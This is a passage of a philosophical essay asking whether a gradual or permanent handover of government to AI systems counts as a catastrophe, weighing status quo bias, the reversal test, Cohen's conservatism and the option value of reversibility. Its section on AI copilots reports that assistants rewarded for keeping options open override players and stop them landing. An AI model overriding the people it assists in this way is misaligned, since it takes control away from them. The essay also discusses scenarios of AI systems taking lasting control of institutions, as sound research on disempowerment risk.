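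Karin Jongsma points out that people with dementia don't choose which values to keep, and she thinks their earlier values should therefore prevail. The defender might say the same of the citizens if their desire for self-government merely faded. Sergeant replies with the case of Carl, who nursed his grandmother through dementia and told his doctor that he would not want to be kept alive in that state. A car crash then destroys his memory of her illness, and he loses his fear of dementia. He didn't choose this change, but few of us chose our values, and Sergeant thinks doctors should clearly follow what Carl wants now because he affirms his current values.

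A more basic difference from Margo's case is that the people of 2200 will be different people from those deciding for them today. Dworkin assumes, as *Eudaimonia and well-being* notes, that the patient is the same person who signed the directive. Critics have questioned this, and *Research Advance Directives* responds that a directive's authority need not depend on strict identity between the two. But Margo and her earlier self at least share a body, a family and a past, and the earlier Margo was deciding about the end of her own life. Jefferson wrote that one generation is to another as one independent nation is to another. A French republican may think Britain would be better off without a king, but this gives her no authority over the British.

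We may still care what happens after our deaths. A woman who spends her life building a parliament has reason to hope it lasts, and later people might give that hope some weight, but she can't require them to stand for election.

The founders of variant B have no more authority over their grandchildren than she has, but they need much more of it. If she leaves only a working parliament, her successors can close it, whereas an AI government that nobody can remove would bind the founders' grandchildren even if they came to want something else.

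## Is the judgment a product of status quo bias?

Someone who wants human control to last may want it mainly because she is used to it. The critic suspects that if she had grown up under AI government, she would have been just as alarmed by a proposal to let elected humans write the laws. If so, she has reason to distrust her judgment, even if she never acts on it.

### Evidence that people favour what they already have

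People stick with an existing option more often than its merits seem to justify, as Samuelson and Zeckhauser found in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). In one task, participants imagined inheriting a large sum and chose between a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Other participants read that much of the money was already in one of these investments and that switching would cost almost nothing. An investment was much more popular when the money was already in it. The effect was also substantial in real decisions, such as university staff's choices of health plans and retirement programmes. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the original scenarios in two experiments, with 311 and 316 US participants, and found strong support for the effect in three.

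A survey of Californian electricity customers, which Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991) analysed in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, is closer to the dispute about AI. One group of customers had much more reliable service than the other. Everyone chose between six combinations of reliability and price, one of which was labelled as the status quo. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, report the results:

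| | Chose their own group's service | Chose the other group's service |
|---|---|---|
| **High-reliability customers** | 60.2% | 5.7% |
| **Low-reliability customers** | 58.3% | 5.8% |

These customers resemble the two populations imagined earlier, one that kept control of its institutions and one that lost it, each preferring its own history. Some of the customers' loyalty may have been reasonable, since a household with frequent power cuts may already have bought a generator. But if we knew only that most people in each group preferred their own service, we couldn't tell which group had the better one.

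Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an "inappropriate (irrational) preference for an option because it preserves the status quo". In another experiment they describe, students received either a mug or a large chocolate bar at random and could then swap. About 90% kept what they had, though we would expect roughly half to have preferred the other gift. The students may have grown fond of their gifts, which isn't irrational. But a judgment about which future would be better for humanity is a claim about the futures themselves, and being fond of one doesn't support it.

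The wording of a choice can also matter, because people tend to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. In one experiment, participants chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain programme, compared with only 22% when the same outcomes were described as deaths.

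"Loss of control" and "disempowerment" likewise take human control as the baseline. Describing the same history as relief from the work of governing might make it sound more attractive, but that wording isn't neutral either. It would be fairer to describe two distant planets, one governed by its inhabitants and one by AI systems, and ask which is doing better.

### The reversal test

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The endowment effect, loss aversion and status quo bias*, describe an economist who bought some Bordeaux years ago at $10 a bottle. Each bottle would now sell for $200 at auction. The economist won't sell any or buy any more at that price, as if the number of bottles already in the cellar were exactly right.

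Bostrom and Ord propose looking for this pattern in moral judgments with what they call the reversal test. Suppose someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall. The test is to ask her whether changing it in the opposite direction would be bad too. If she says yes, she is committed to saying that the present level is a local optimum, better than the levels just above and below it. When a quantity can take many values, very few of them are local optima, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the world were already at one. She therefore has to explain why the present level is best, and if she can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

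Their main example is human intelligence. Many people think that safely raising everyone's intelligence would do more harm than good, but hardly any of them would want to lower it.

We can apply the test to disempowerment by looking at the share of collective decisions that people can effectively determine. A decision doesn't count if a minister signs whatever a system puts in front of her. Someone who calls disempowerment a catastrophe thinks a large fall in this share would be terrible, so we ask whether they would welcome a rise.

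She may well say yes. Nobody really decides how an arms race develops, when a financial crisis arrives or which technologies appear first, and many people who fear losing control to AI wish humanity could decide such things together. Anyone who thinks people as a whole have too little say today passes the test. Objecting only that the rich have too much influence isn't enough, because that objection is about how people divide control among themselves and leaves open whether the total should be higher.

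Someone who thinks that today's share is about right has more to explain. She might say that more collective control would make things worse because governments that tried to plan whole economies did badly, and that less would also make things worse because institutions that no longer depended on people would stop serving them. If she can support both of these separate reasons, she has met the challenge.

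The catastrophe verdict may also not favour the status quo at all. Ord, who helped devise the reversal test, defines existential catastrophe by lost potential, so anyone who uses his definition compares AI government with the best that humanity could achieve, which may be nothing like the world today. Status quo bias could still affect their estimates, because they know human government at first hand and have to imagine AI government.

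Bostrom and Ord also discuss the power of one generation over the next. Some critics of genetic enhancement say it would give parents too much control over their children. But parents already influence what their children will be like through their choice of partner, when they have children, what the mother eats during pregnancy and how they bring the children up. Bostrom and Ord ask whether critics who think more influence would be bad also think less would be good. The philosopher Michael Sandel may pass this test, they think, because he seems to hold that parents already have too much influence.

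The same question applies to people who object to a permanent handover because it would give its founders too much power over their descendants. Jefferson can answer it easily, since he wanted every law to expire after 19 years. Someone who is content with a constitution that is very hard to amend has to explain why that much power over later people is acceptable but slightly more would not be. She can still object to an AI government that nobody can ever remove, because it would increase that power by much more.

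### Four defences of the present level

People who reject a change in either direction may still have good reasons. Bostrom and Ord consider four kinds of reason that opponents of cognitive enhancement might give, and none of them applies as well to human control.

One could argue that evolution has already found the best level of human control, because societies that left too much or too little to human decision have died out. Similarly, the ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to ideal, because animals with much larger or smaller hearts would have left fewer descendants. But selection favours whatever spreads, which may not be good for people, and what worked in one environment can fail in another. A taste for sugar helped our ancestors when food was scarce but harms people who can buy chocolate whenever they like. No past society could have let a machine write its budget,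 so history can't have selected against it.

Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, suggests that the inclination to keep things as they are may have some lasting adaptive value. If so, we should be a little slower to dismiss it. But the same inclination would lead people living under an AI government to keep that government, so it is no reason to favor human control in particular.

Transition costs are another reason to leave things alone. The United States might be better off with the metric system and still be right not to switch, because switching would be expensive. Handing government to AI systems would also be expensive and might cause years of confusion. But these problems would arise once, while any benefits could last for centuries. Such problems might justify staying where we are, but they wouldn't make life after the handover a catastrophe.

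A defender might also argue that it may be prudent to avoid a change that could bring small gains or enormous losses. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty by itself favours neither side, because the unforeseen effects may be good. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or most of the other benefits.

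Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, is less sure that the tribe would have gained overall. Its members would probably have lived longer, but he sees no good reason to think they would have been happier, because people in pre-industrial societies seem to be at least as happy as people in industrial ones.

Human control also carries serious risks, such as wars and epidemics that AI ministers might prevent. The defender therefore has to explain why the bad surprises of a handover would outweigh the good ones. Her best explanation is that people might be unable to correct the bad ones.

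The remaining defence appeals to person-affecting ethics, the view that we should judge acts by their effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On this view there may be no reason to create cleverer people, since nobody is worse off if we don't. Bostrom and Ord answer that the view still gives us reasons concerning people who already exist. Almost everyone would think it foolish to lower their own intelligence by eating lead paint. If becoming slightly less intelligent would be bad for someone, becoming slightly more intelligent should be good for them, unless they are already at the ideal level.

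This defence is of little use to someone who condemns the contented country. Because of the non-identity problem, it could support at most a complaint on behalf of people who were alive when the handover happened.

### Small handovers and very large ones

Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that their test tends to give a less definite verdict on very large changes. Suppose people effectively determine 70% of collective decisions today. Someone who objects to both 69% and 71% is claiming that the best level lies within a very narrow band. Objecting to both 0% and 100% requires only that some level in between be better than either extreme, which would not be much of a coincidence.

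A person who calls complete disempowerment a catastrophe therefore need not think that 70% is ideal. She might want people to delegate much more than they do now and still think that delegating everything would be terrible.

The critic can reply that gradual disempowerment consists of many small handovers rather than one enormous change, and that the reversal test works best on small changes. This is a fair challenge to someone who opposes every handover. If she wouldn't take the timing of traffic lights back from a computer, she needs to explain why the computer shouldn't set the bus timetable as well.

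But her inability to answer suggests at most that people should delegate somewhat more, without showing how much more. If the best level were 50%, every step from 70% down to 50% would be an improvement, and every step after that would make things worse. Someone who had welcomed the earlier steps could consistently oppose the later ones, even though each was small.

Clarke argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise. He also thinks that they need to clarify the burden of proof it imposes, and that they overlook one way of meeting it. Even setting his arguments aside, human control may not be a good subject for the test. The test is meant for a quantity that varies continuously, and the share of decisions made by humans is a crude measure of control because it counts naming a bridge and declaring a war as one decision each.

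Some decisions also determine who makes the others. In variant A of the contented country, the citizens may leave every law to AI systems but can still vote those systems out, whereas in variant B they can't. The variants differ by only one decision, but citizens who lose it also lose their way of recovering all the rest. A defender can therefore accept a large fall in the share of decisions that people make and still object strongly to a very small further fall.

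### An outage and a double reversal

Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test, which they illustrate with a hypothetical disaster. A poison that nobody can remove enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage. Surely people should take it. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear. If nobody does anything, people will become more intelligent than they were before the disaster.

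Pouring more poison into the water to prevent this would be absurd. But without more poison, people will end up where the therapy would have taken them had there been no disaster. Bostrom and Ord argue that if the result is good in one case, it should be good in the other. They think the example works by separating two ideas of the status quo: the present level of something and what happens if nobody interferes.

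We can construct a similar case about control, although the answers are less obvious. Suppose people decide 80 of every 100 public matters and AI systems decide the other 20, such as the timing of traffic lights. An outage returns those 20 to people. To compensate, the government delegates 20 different matters, including hospital budgets and school timetables, to systems that still work, so people are back to deciding 80. When the outage ends, the old systems start up again, and people will decide only 60 if nobody does anything. Should they reclaim the 20 that they delegated?

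Someone who fears disempowerment may not accept the first step. Nobody wants a damaged brain, but she might be happy for people to decide all 100 matters for a while, if they had the time. The argument would then not apply to her. If she does accept the delegation, it is probably because officials were overworked, and that reason disappears when the outage ends. She can then consistently say that people should take the 20 decisions back.

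Bostrom and Ord allow answers of this kind. They imagine people taking growth hormone to prevent a fall in average height. If that threat disappeared, people might reasonably stop taking the hormone, since buildings and clothes suit their present height and nobody gains much if everyone is taller.

Suppose instead that she would leave hospital budgets with the AI systems. If they have spent the money better than officials did, that is a good reason to leave the budgets with them, and it suggests that the government should have delegated these budgets even without an outage. But she may instead be reluctant to take the budgets back because the officials who understood them have retired and everyone else has become used to not thinking about them. Her answer would then show a preference for the *new* status quo, the bias that the test is supposed to remove. Bostrom and Ord doubt that it would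 matter much if people in their example had become used to the idea of enhancement. Becoming used to AI control could matter a great deal in the outage case, because people lose skills that they don't use.

They also imagine a series of poisonings, each of which makes people more intelligent, and ask whether people should stop it at any point. In the case of control, three more outages of the same kind would reduce the human share from 60 to 40, then 20, then nothing. Even someone who approved of the first delegation would have a good reason to stop before the last, because the final 20 decisions would include whether to take back any of the others.

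According to Clarke, no philosopher seemed to have applied the double reversal test in a published article or book by 2016, ten years after it appeared. The outage case suggests one reason the test is difficult to use. The poisoned water example is persuasive because almost everyone already agrees that brain damage is bad, but people who disagree about whether human control is valuable will also disagree about whether to reclaim the delegated decisions.

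### Is it a mistake to keep something because it exists?

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He thinks a person may value a thing as the particular thing it is, or for its special relation to her, and not just for the amount of value it contains. He also thinks people must accept some things as given.

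Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, illustrates the idea with the Book of Job. God allows Satan to destroy Job's family and later gives him ten children. However wonderful these children are, Job still has reason to regret losing the ones he had before. Cohen suggests that valuing something is like loving someone in this respect.

If Cohen is right, some people who seem to fail the reversal test can pass it. A person may say that giving people either more or less control would damage existing practices that she values, such as jury trials or the habit of arguing about politics with neighbours. Nebel accepts that this would give her a reason to resist change in both directions. He calls it only a partial rescue, because the benefits of the change might still outweigh the damage.

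In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's essays, Bader sets out the condition for replacing something, which is that the new thing must be better than the old one by more than the extra weight the old one has because it exists. Suppose a parliament is worth 50 and its existence gives it an extra weight of 10. An AI government worth 70 would justify replacing the parliament, but one worth 55 would not, even though it would be better.

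Cohen's principle can therefore justify keeping human government when the alternative is slightly better. It can't easily justify calling the change an existential catastrophe, because the extra weight it gives to existing value would have to be comparable to most of the value that humanity could ever achieve. A weight that large would also imply that our ancestors were wrong to replace absolute monarchy, provided there was something valuable about it. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, similarly find no sweeping objection to enhancement in Cohen's view, though they think his arguments may support some limits on how people go about it. In the case of AI government, Cohen's arguments might give us reason to choose a handover that preserved the jury over one that abolished it.

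Nebel also questions whether the experiments show that people are irrational. He defines status quo bias as a disposition to prefer something because it is the status quo, and leaves open whether this is a mistake. Many economists think it is, but they also tend to hold that rationality means pursuing whatever one happens to want, and Nebel argues that they can't easily hold both views. Better information wouldn't always remove the preference, since people show it even when they seem to know as much about the alternative. Calling the preference arbitrary assumes that nothing about the thing preferred gives a good reason for it.

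He imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right, with no cost, confusion or extra accidents. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because Britain drives on it now. Driving on the left isn't valuable in itself, so the country would lose nothing worth keeping.

Much of the dispute about bias therefore depends on whether human control can be replaced without loss, like the custom of driving on the left, or is more like Job's first children, whose loss later children didn't undo. Someone who values self-government as a way to get good laws should be willing to exchange it for a better way, but someone who thinks it valuable for people to direct their own affairs will feel that something has been lost even if the new laws are excellent. The reversal test can't settle this, because the disagreement is about whether self-government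 is good for its own sake.

Nebel warns that people can use Cohen's principle as an excuse to give existing things too much weight. The principle offers no reason to preserve injustice or harm, and human governments have been responsible for a great deal of both. A defender who relies on Cohen should be able to specify which parts of human control she wants to keep.

### The same bias in contented people

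The evidence of status quo bias applies both to people who favour human control and to people who are content without it. In the electricity survey, 58.3% of the customers with unreliable service preferred to keep it. The citizens of variant C, where control slipped away without a vote, may approve of AI government for a similar reason. If the critic dismisses our attachment to parliaments as bias, they can't assume that those citizens' attachment to AI ministers reflects what is good.

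Bader points out that Cohen's principle also gives a replacement extra weight once it exists. In the earlier example, people should refuse an AI government worth 55, because their parliament is worth 60 including the extra 10. But if they accept it anyway, it gains an extra 10 too. Looking back, they have lost 60 and gained 65, so they should be glad of the change, or at least not regret it. Bader regards this as a problem for Cohen.

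The principle might even prevent people from correcting a mistake. Suppose the country could have had a better AI government, worth 62, which would have justified replacing the parliament. Having settled for the one worth 55, people now have reason to keep it, because 62 falls short of the 65 needed to justify replacing it.

The reversal test is harder to apply to contented people. In variant A, we could ask the citizens whether they want to give up their power to dismiss the AI ministers or take some decisions back. If they reject both, they must explain why the present arrangement is best, just as we must. In variant C, people already decide almost nothing, so there is hardly any lower level to ask about. It also takes no coincidence for the best level of something to be at the end of the scale. The best number of plane crashes, for example, is zero. The citizens of C could therefore be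 strongly biased without the test detecting it.

Enthusiasts for AI government today may have a different bias. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that opponents of enhancement could accuse its supporters of favouring whatever is new. *Biases in bioethics*, a review of errors in moral reasoning about medicine, lists "progress bias" as well as status quo bias. Hanson thinks that fear of change has led people to reject good things. Even if he is right, someone who welcomes every change isn't a better judge of which ones are good.

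Nebel suggests that a more general sign of status quo bias is that a person would lose her preference if she learned that what she preferred was not the status quo. Suppose the citizens of variant C learned that a hidden human civil service had been writing their laws all along, and that the AI systems had only announced them. Some might be appalled and demand that the AI systems take over. If most of them didn't mind and wanted everything to go on as before, it would be hard to believe that they had ever had much of a view about AI government.

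We could try the same experiment on ourselves. Suppose a newspaper revealed that AI systems had secretly been writing our laws for thirty years. Some people would want control back immediately, and would still want it after the shock of the deception had worn off. Others would decide that those years had gone reasonably well and prefer to leave the systems in place. Before the story appeared, both groups might have said that they valued human control highly.

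## What does irreversibility add, and how much is an open choice worth?

People who learned from a newspaper that AI systems had been writing their laws for thirty years could take the work back only if somebody still knew how to do it. Many who fear disempowerment think the real danger is that it might be irreversible. Voters can correct most political mistakes at the next election, but they might never be able to correct this one. The argument also seems to avoid the four charges, because it requires only that later people still be able to choose self-government, not that they value it.

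### What can block a return

People may be unable to return to self-government because they lack the means, because no institution allows it, or because nobody wants to.

Material irreversibility sets in when people stop practising the work that AI does for them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect companies to give AI systems whole departments, and then supply chains too large for any person to manage. People lose the skills they would need to take over again, and their livelihoods come to depend on the systems. Switching the systems off would be like switching off the power grid, which no country can do without enormous harm. Kulveit and colleagues add that the skills may start to disappear before AI takes over an occupation, because people who expect it to do so have less reason to train. The shortage of trained people then becomes another reason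 to use AI.

Institutional irreversibility is clearest in variant B of the contented country, where people voted for AI government and have no procedure for undoing the vote. Even where a procedure exists, it can fail in practice. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even the most abhorrent systems of the past relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and needed no human soldiers would not face that limit. Rivalry between states could also make a procedure fail. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country without AI in its armed forces would be outmatched, so a government might leave the systems in charge even if its voters wanted them gone.

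Motivational irreversibility is easy to confuse with contentment. The citizens of variant A can dismiss their AI ministers at any election but don't want to, much as a happily married person doesn't want a divorce. If learning that the ministers were incompetent would change their minds, they still have everything they need to return to human control. Their loss of control is motivationally irreversible only if nothing they could learn, even that the ministers were governing very badly, would make them want to return.

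Each obstacle tends to create the others. If nobody wants to govern, nobody trains for it, and if people suddenly changed their minds two generations later, none of them would be able to run the water supply. People would also have to overcome all three obstacles to regain control. If they had an even chance of regaining the wish, then an even chance of getting the institutions to act on it, then an even chance of finding the means, their overall chance would be one in eight.

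### When is a loss permanent?

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. If people regained control after ten years, they could not get those ten years back. A useful definition of irreversibility has to be narrower.

In their failure-mode analysis of October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if no realistic means of restoration remains. They warn against inferring permanence from the passage of time alone. Suppose the citizens of variant C, where control slipped away without a vote, have not taken it back after two hundred years. This shows that they have been powerless for two centuries, but to call their loss permanent, we would also have to explain what will prevent them from ever regaining control.

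Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish people's current influence from their chance of avoiding its permanent loss. A country under military occupation may have very little influence but excellent prospects of recovering it. A prosperous democracy that is closing its schools of public administration may be in the opposite position. To keep recovery possible, they recommend retaining expertise, decision rights that people can contest, independent infrastructure and workable alternatives. They think these measures may have to begin well before any crisis.

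Their definition applies less clearly to a population that has trained officials and a working procedure but will never want to use them. A procedure that nobody will ever start is arguably not a realistic means of restoration. But the critic can fairly object that this treats a settled opinion as an obstacle. Hardly anyone today would want slavery back, whatever they learned about its economic benefits, and we don't regard this as a defect in our judgment.

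Permanence also comes in degrees. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* measures it by how far an action's effects would fade on their own and how far people could reverse them. A handover that would take thirty years of retraining to undo is neither permanent nor easy to correct, and thirty years may be too long if the ministers are doing serious harm.

### Why permanence isn't bad in itself

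Smallpox eradication, which the World Health Organization declared in 1980, was meant to be irreversible, and its permanence is part of what makes it so good. Countries could stop vaccinating everyone because the disease is not expected to return. An admirer of AI government can hope for the same kind of permanence.

Permanence raises the stakes in both directions. Suppose AI government makes life worse by one point a year. People lose ten points if they correct the mistake after ten years, but a thousand if they are stuck with it for a thousand years. If AI government instead makes life better by one point a year, they gain a thousand points over the same thousand years.

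But people can get the larger benefit without permanence by continuing to renew an arrangement that works. If they choose well, a reversible handover gives them the thousand good years and spares them most of the bad ones. The advantage of reversibility therefore comes entirely from their ability to find out which kind of government they have and to act on what they find.

### The irreversibility effect

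Economists first analysed this advantage in disputes about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the irreversible development of a wilderness. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, discussed a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner who expects to learn more about the value of the land has an extra reason to leave it undeveloped for now. This is called the irreversibility effect.

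The usual way to compare such options is to work out the average payoff of each and choose the higher one. Henry showed that planners who simply replace uncertain quantities with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if they have no particular dislike of risk. The mistake is to overlook that someone who waits can respond to what she learns. If *H* is the unknown value of a handover and refusing it is worth 0, then

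E[max(*H*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*H*], 0)

where E stands for the average over everything that might turn out to be true. On the left, people find out what *H* is and then choose. On the right, they choose first. Choosing after learning can never be worse on average, provided that waiting is free, and it is better whenever the news might change the decision.

Waiting usually has drawbacks. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) gives the rule that investors should commit to a project only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information they would gain by waiting. According to an OECD text on cost-benefit analysis, the value of this information, called quasi-option value, requires an opportunity to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. If people will know no more in fifty years than they know today, they gain nothing by postponing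 the decision.

Gradual disempowerment is harder to analyse than the ring road because people can hand over any share of their decisions for good. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains that the original results cover all-or-nothing choices and choices whose benefits increase in a straight line. We therefore need to know whether the irreversibility effect holds here too, meaning that people who expect to learn more should hand over a smaller share now. Epstein argued in 1980 that the effect fails if later benefits depend directly on the earlier choice, and not just on the options it leaves open. Government is probably like that, since officials who have delegated for years tend to get worse at the work. Narain and colleagues reply, using one of Epstein's own examples, that the effect can still hold in such cases, and that the two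 real exceptions they discuss are probably unimportant in practice. If they are right, it is reasonable to presume that people should be slower to give up control irrevocably when they expect to learn more, though a large enough benefit from acting now could outweigh that presumption.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a permanent handover would immediately add 10 points of benefit. It would then turn out either well, adding another 100 points, or badly, subtracting 100. People think it has a 60% chance of turning out well. Refusing the handover counts as 0. If people wait, they give up the immediate 10 points but learn how the handover would turn out before deciding.

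| | If the handover is good (60%) | If the handover is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hand over now, permanently** | 110 | −90 | 30 |
| **Wait, learn, then decide** | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| **Hand over now, with a way back** | 110 | 10 | 70 |

A permanent handover is worth 30 points on average, so someone who compared it only with permanent refusal would accept it. But waiting is worth 60, because people give up 10 points and avoid an expected loss of 40.

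The last row describes something like variant A. People try AI government, enjoy the immediate benefit, and end the experiment if it goes badly. This is better than waiting unless ending the experiment would lose them more than 25 points. So the example supports keeping the power to dismiss AI ministers rather than banning them.

Another reason to prefer a trial is that it would teach people more about AI government than waiting would. Fisher and Hanemann explain in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that Arrow and Fisher assumed independent learning, meaning that information about a wilderness arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. But people may learn very little about AI government by waiting, just as they don't find out whether they like living abroad by staying at home. A trial still wouldn't teach them everything they need to know. Ministers whom voters can dismiss may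 govern better than ministers whom nobody can remove, so a good record during the trial would be weaker evidence about a permanent handover.

### If later judgment fails

The example so far assumes that everyone in it can recognise a bad handover. If nobody regrets the loss of control, that assumption may be false.

Let *q* be the chance that people who waited still recognise a bad handover and refuse it. They always accept a good one, which contributes 60 points to the average. In the bad case, which has a 40% chance, they make the mistake with probability 1 − *q* and lose 100. Waiting is then worth

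60 − 40(1 − *q*) = 20 + 40*q*

This exceeds the 30 points from handing over now only if *q* is above 0.25. If *q* is 0, people who wait still accept the handover, and they lose 10 points because of the delay. An option that nobody will want to use when it matters is worth very little, even if the law fully protects it.

A threshold of one in four may not seem high, and it falls as the possible loss grows. In general, waiting is better than handing over now if the chance of a bad handover, times the loss it would cause, times *q*, exceeds the benefit people give up by waiting. If the loss were 1,000 points instead of 100, *q* would only need to exceed 0.025.

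Anyone who thinks the loss would be an existential catastrophe should also compare waiting with refusing for ever, which is worth 0. When the loss is 1,000, waiting is worth 60 − 400(1 − *q*), which is above 0 only if *q* is above 0.85. If she gives later people an 80% chance of spotting the danger, she should prefer an unrepealable ban to leaving the choice to them. The worse she thinks the outcome would be, the more she has to trust later generations before she can recommend an open choice. If she doesn't trust them that much, she has to defend the ban, which takes away an option they might want.

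The value of a trial also depends on people's judgment. Let *r* be the chance that people already living under AI government would recognise that it was bad and manage to end it. The trial is then worth 30 + 40*r*. In this simple model it is never worse than a permanent handover, but it can be worse than waiting if life under AI ministers weakens people's judgment or their ability to act on it. If *q* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.5, waiting is worth 56 and the trial 50. With these payoffs, waiting is better whenever *r* is more than 0.25 below *q*. The size of that gap depends on what shapes people's preferences in the meantime.

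### What waiting costs

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that delay often reduces the total benefit of an action, and that people sometimes miss the chance to take it. Suppose the 10 points in the example are the benefit of one decade. If people needed five decades to learn whether the handover was good, they would lose 50 points by waiting, which is more than the 40 they could gain from even perfect judgment. With these payoffs, they should wait at most four decades.

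Delay also harms particular people. A patient with a fatal disease that AI ministers would have cured within ten years dies because of the delay. If we compare futures by how much of humanity's potential they realise, as Ord does, a decade's delay hardly matters. If we give special weight to people who already exist, her death and millions like it may count for more than the risk to people not yet born. Neither the irreversibility effect nor the arithmetic settles which comparison we should use.

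A single country also cannot always decide to wait. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a competition in which those who refuse to rely on AI fall behind those who do, so more reckless rivals may settle the question for a cautious country and everybody else. The contented country avoids this problem only because it stands for all of humanity. Real countries would need agreements that their rivals kept.

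However, people who postpone a permanent handover can use AI in the meantime. The dying patient needs a cure, and removable ministers might find it just as quickly as irremovable ones. By waiting, people therefore lose only whatever irremovable ministers could achieve beyond what removable ones would, and it is hard to say what that might be.

The less obvious cost is keeping the way back open. Somebody would have to pay to train people for work that machines do better, and pay for independent systems that stood idle most of the time. Every year, a human or AI finance minister could save money by cutting those systems. If a country delegated freely while neglecting to keep the way back open, its people would think they were in variant A when they had drifted most of the way to variant C.

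### When waiting turns into refusal

People who wait may also mistakenly turn down a good handover. Suppose they always refuse a bad handover but accept a good one only with probability *s*. Waiting is then worth 60*s*, so they do better by waiting only if *s* is above 0.5. If they instead decided by tossing a coin, whether the handover was good or bad, waiting would be worth only 10. An open choice therefore has value only if people can tell a good handover from a bad one, and caution alone doesn't ensure that they can.

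They might well fail this test. Evidence of status quo bias suggests that people who have governed themselves for another century will find reasons to carry on, even if the case for AI government has become very strong. If the law began as a pause, there might by then be an agency to enforce it, with staff who have an interest in the pause continuing. People could also lose the option altogether, for instance if a war destroyed the computer chip industry.

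The critic can therefore object that waiting isn't neutral. Still, people who wrongly refuse AI government this year can usually accept it next year, so they must repeat their mistake many times before it does as much harm as a mistaken permanent handover does at once. Jefferson's 19-year limit would help by making each generation reconsider the ban, though people can also vote to renew it out of habit.

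### The autopilot that will not land

Keeping as many options open as possible may be a good principle for humanity, but engineers' experience with machines built on a similar principle shows that things go wrong when it is the only one.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, wanted an AI assistant to help people without having to guess what they were trying to do. They rewarded it partly for increasing the person's "empowerment", which measures roughly how many distinguishable future states the person could bring about. Formally, the empowerment of a state *s* is

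max I(*A*; *S* | *s*)

where *A* is the person's sequence of actions, *S* is the state they end up in, and I is the mutual information between them, or how much knowing the actions reveals about the result. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. If nothing the person does makes any difference, it is zero.

Twenty people tried a simplified version of this in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot shared the controls but could not see the flags. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that also received a small bonus for keeping the craft controllable. But when the bonus was too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. A craft can reach more places from the air than after it has landed, so an assistant rewarded mostly for keeping options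 open has little incentive to let the player land.

Other copilot designs have had similar trouble. Players in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) complained that theirs stabilised the craft too aggressively and slowed its descent, though it avoided many crashes. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), eight people playing alone crashed 85.8% of the time. A copilot reduced this to 3.6%, but in 13.8% of trials it kept them from landing before time ran out, which never happened when they played alone. Players preferred a more selective assistant, which ran out of time in only 0.1% of trials.

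A civilisation that cared only about keeping its options open would never settle another planet, adopt a constitution or let its citizens make binding promises, because each of these rules something out. We want options because we expect to use some of them. Those who want to preserve human control should therefore defend only the power to revise the most important collective decisions. With that power, people can commit to a choice and still change it if it turns out to be bad.

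Counting options is also a poor guide to which ones matter. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can open several doors for a person. Opening a door doesn't help if it is too small to walk through, or if it leads to the same room as a door that is already open. A legal right to dismiss AI ministers is like the door that is too small if nobody could replace them.

### What uncertainty about values can answer

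In the worked example, we gave a bad handover a value of −100 without specifying the standard by which it is bad. In the disputed case, the people who live under it are content. If their contentment is all that matters, the outcome we called bad is as good as the other one, and both are worth +100. Handing over now is then worth 110 and waiting is worth 100, so there is no reason to wait. Irreversibility can make an unregretted loss more serious if the loss is bad for some other reason, but it can't show that the loss is bad.

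The defender can argue for waiting without being sure that self-government matters for its own sake. Let *v* be the chance that a permanent loss of control is as bad as −100 even though nobody regrets it, and suppose that otherwise it is worth +100. Waiting still loses 10 points, but it now avoids an expected loss of 40 × *v* × *q*, so it is worthwhile if *v* × *q* is more than 0.25. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that contentment is enough should therefore wait if *q*, the chance that later people would recognise a bad handover, is more than 0.5.

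This also greatly weakens the charge that she is imposing her values, because her reason for asking for time is that they may be wrong. But if she might be wrong about the importance of human control, she also has a reason not to forbid AI government forever.

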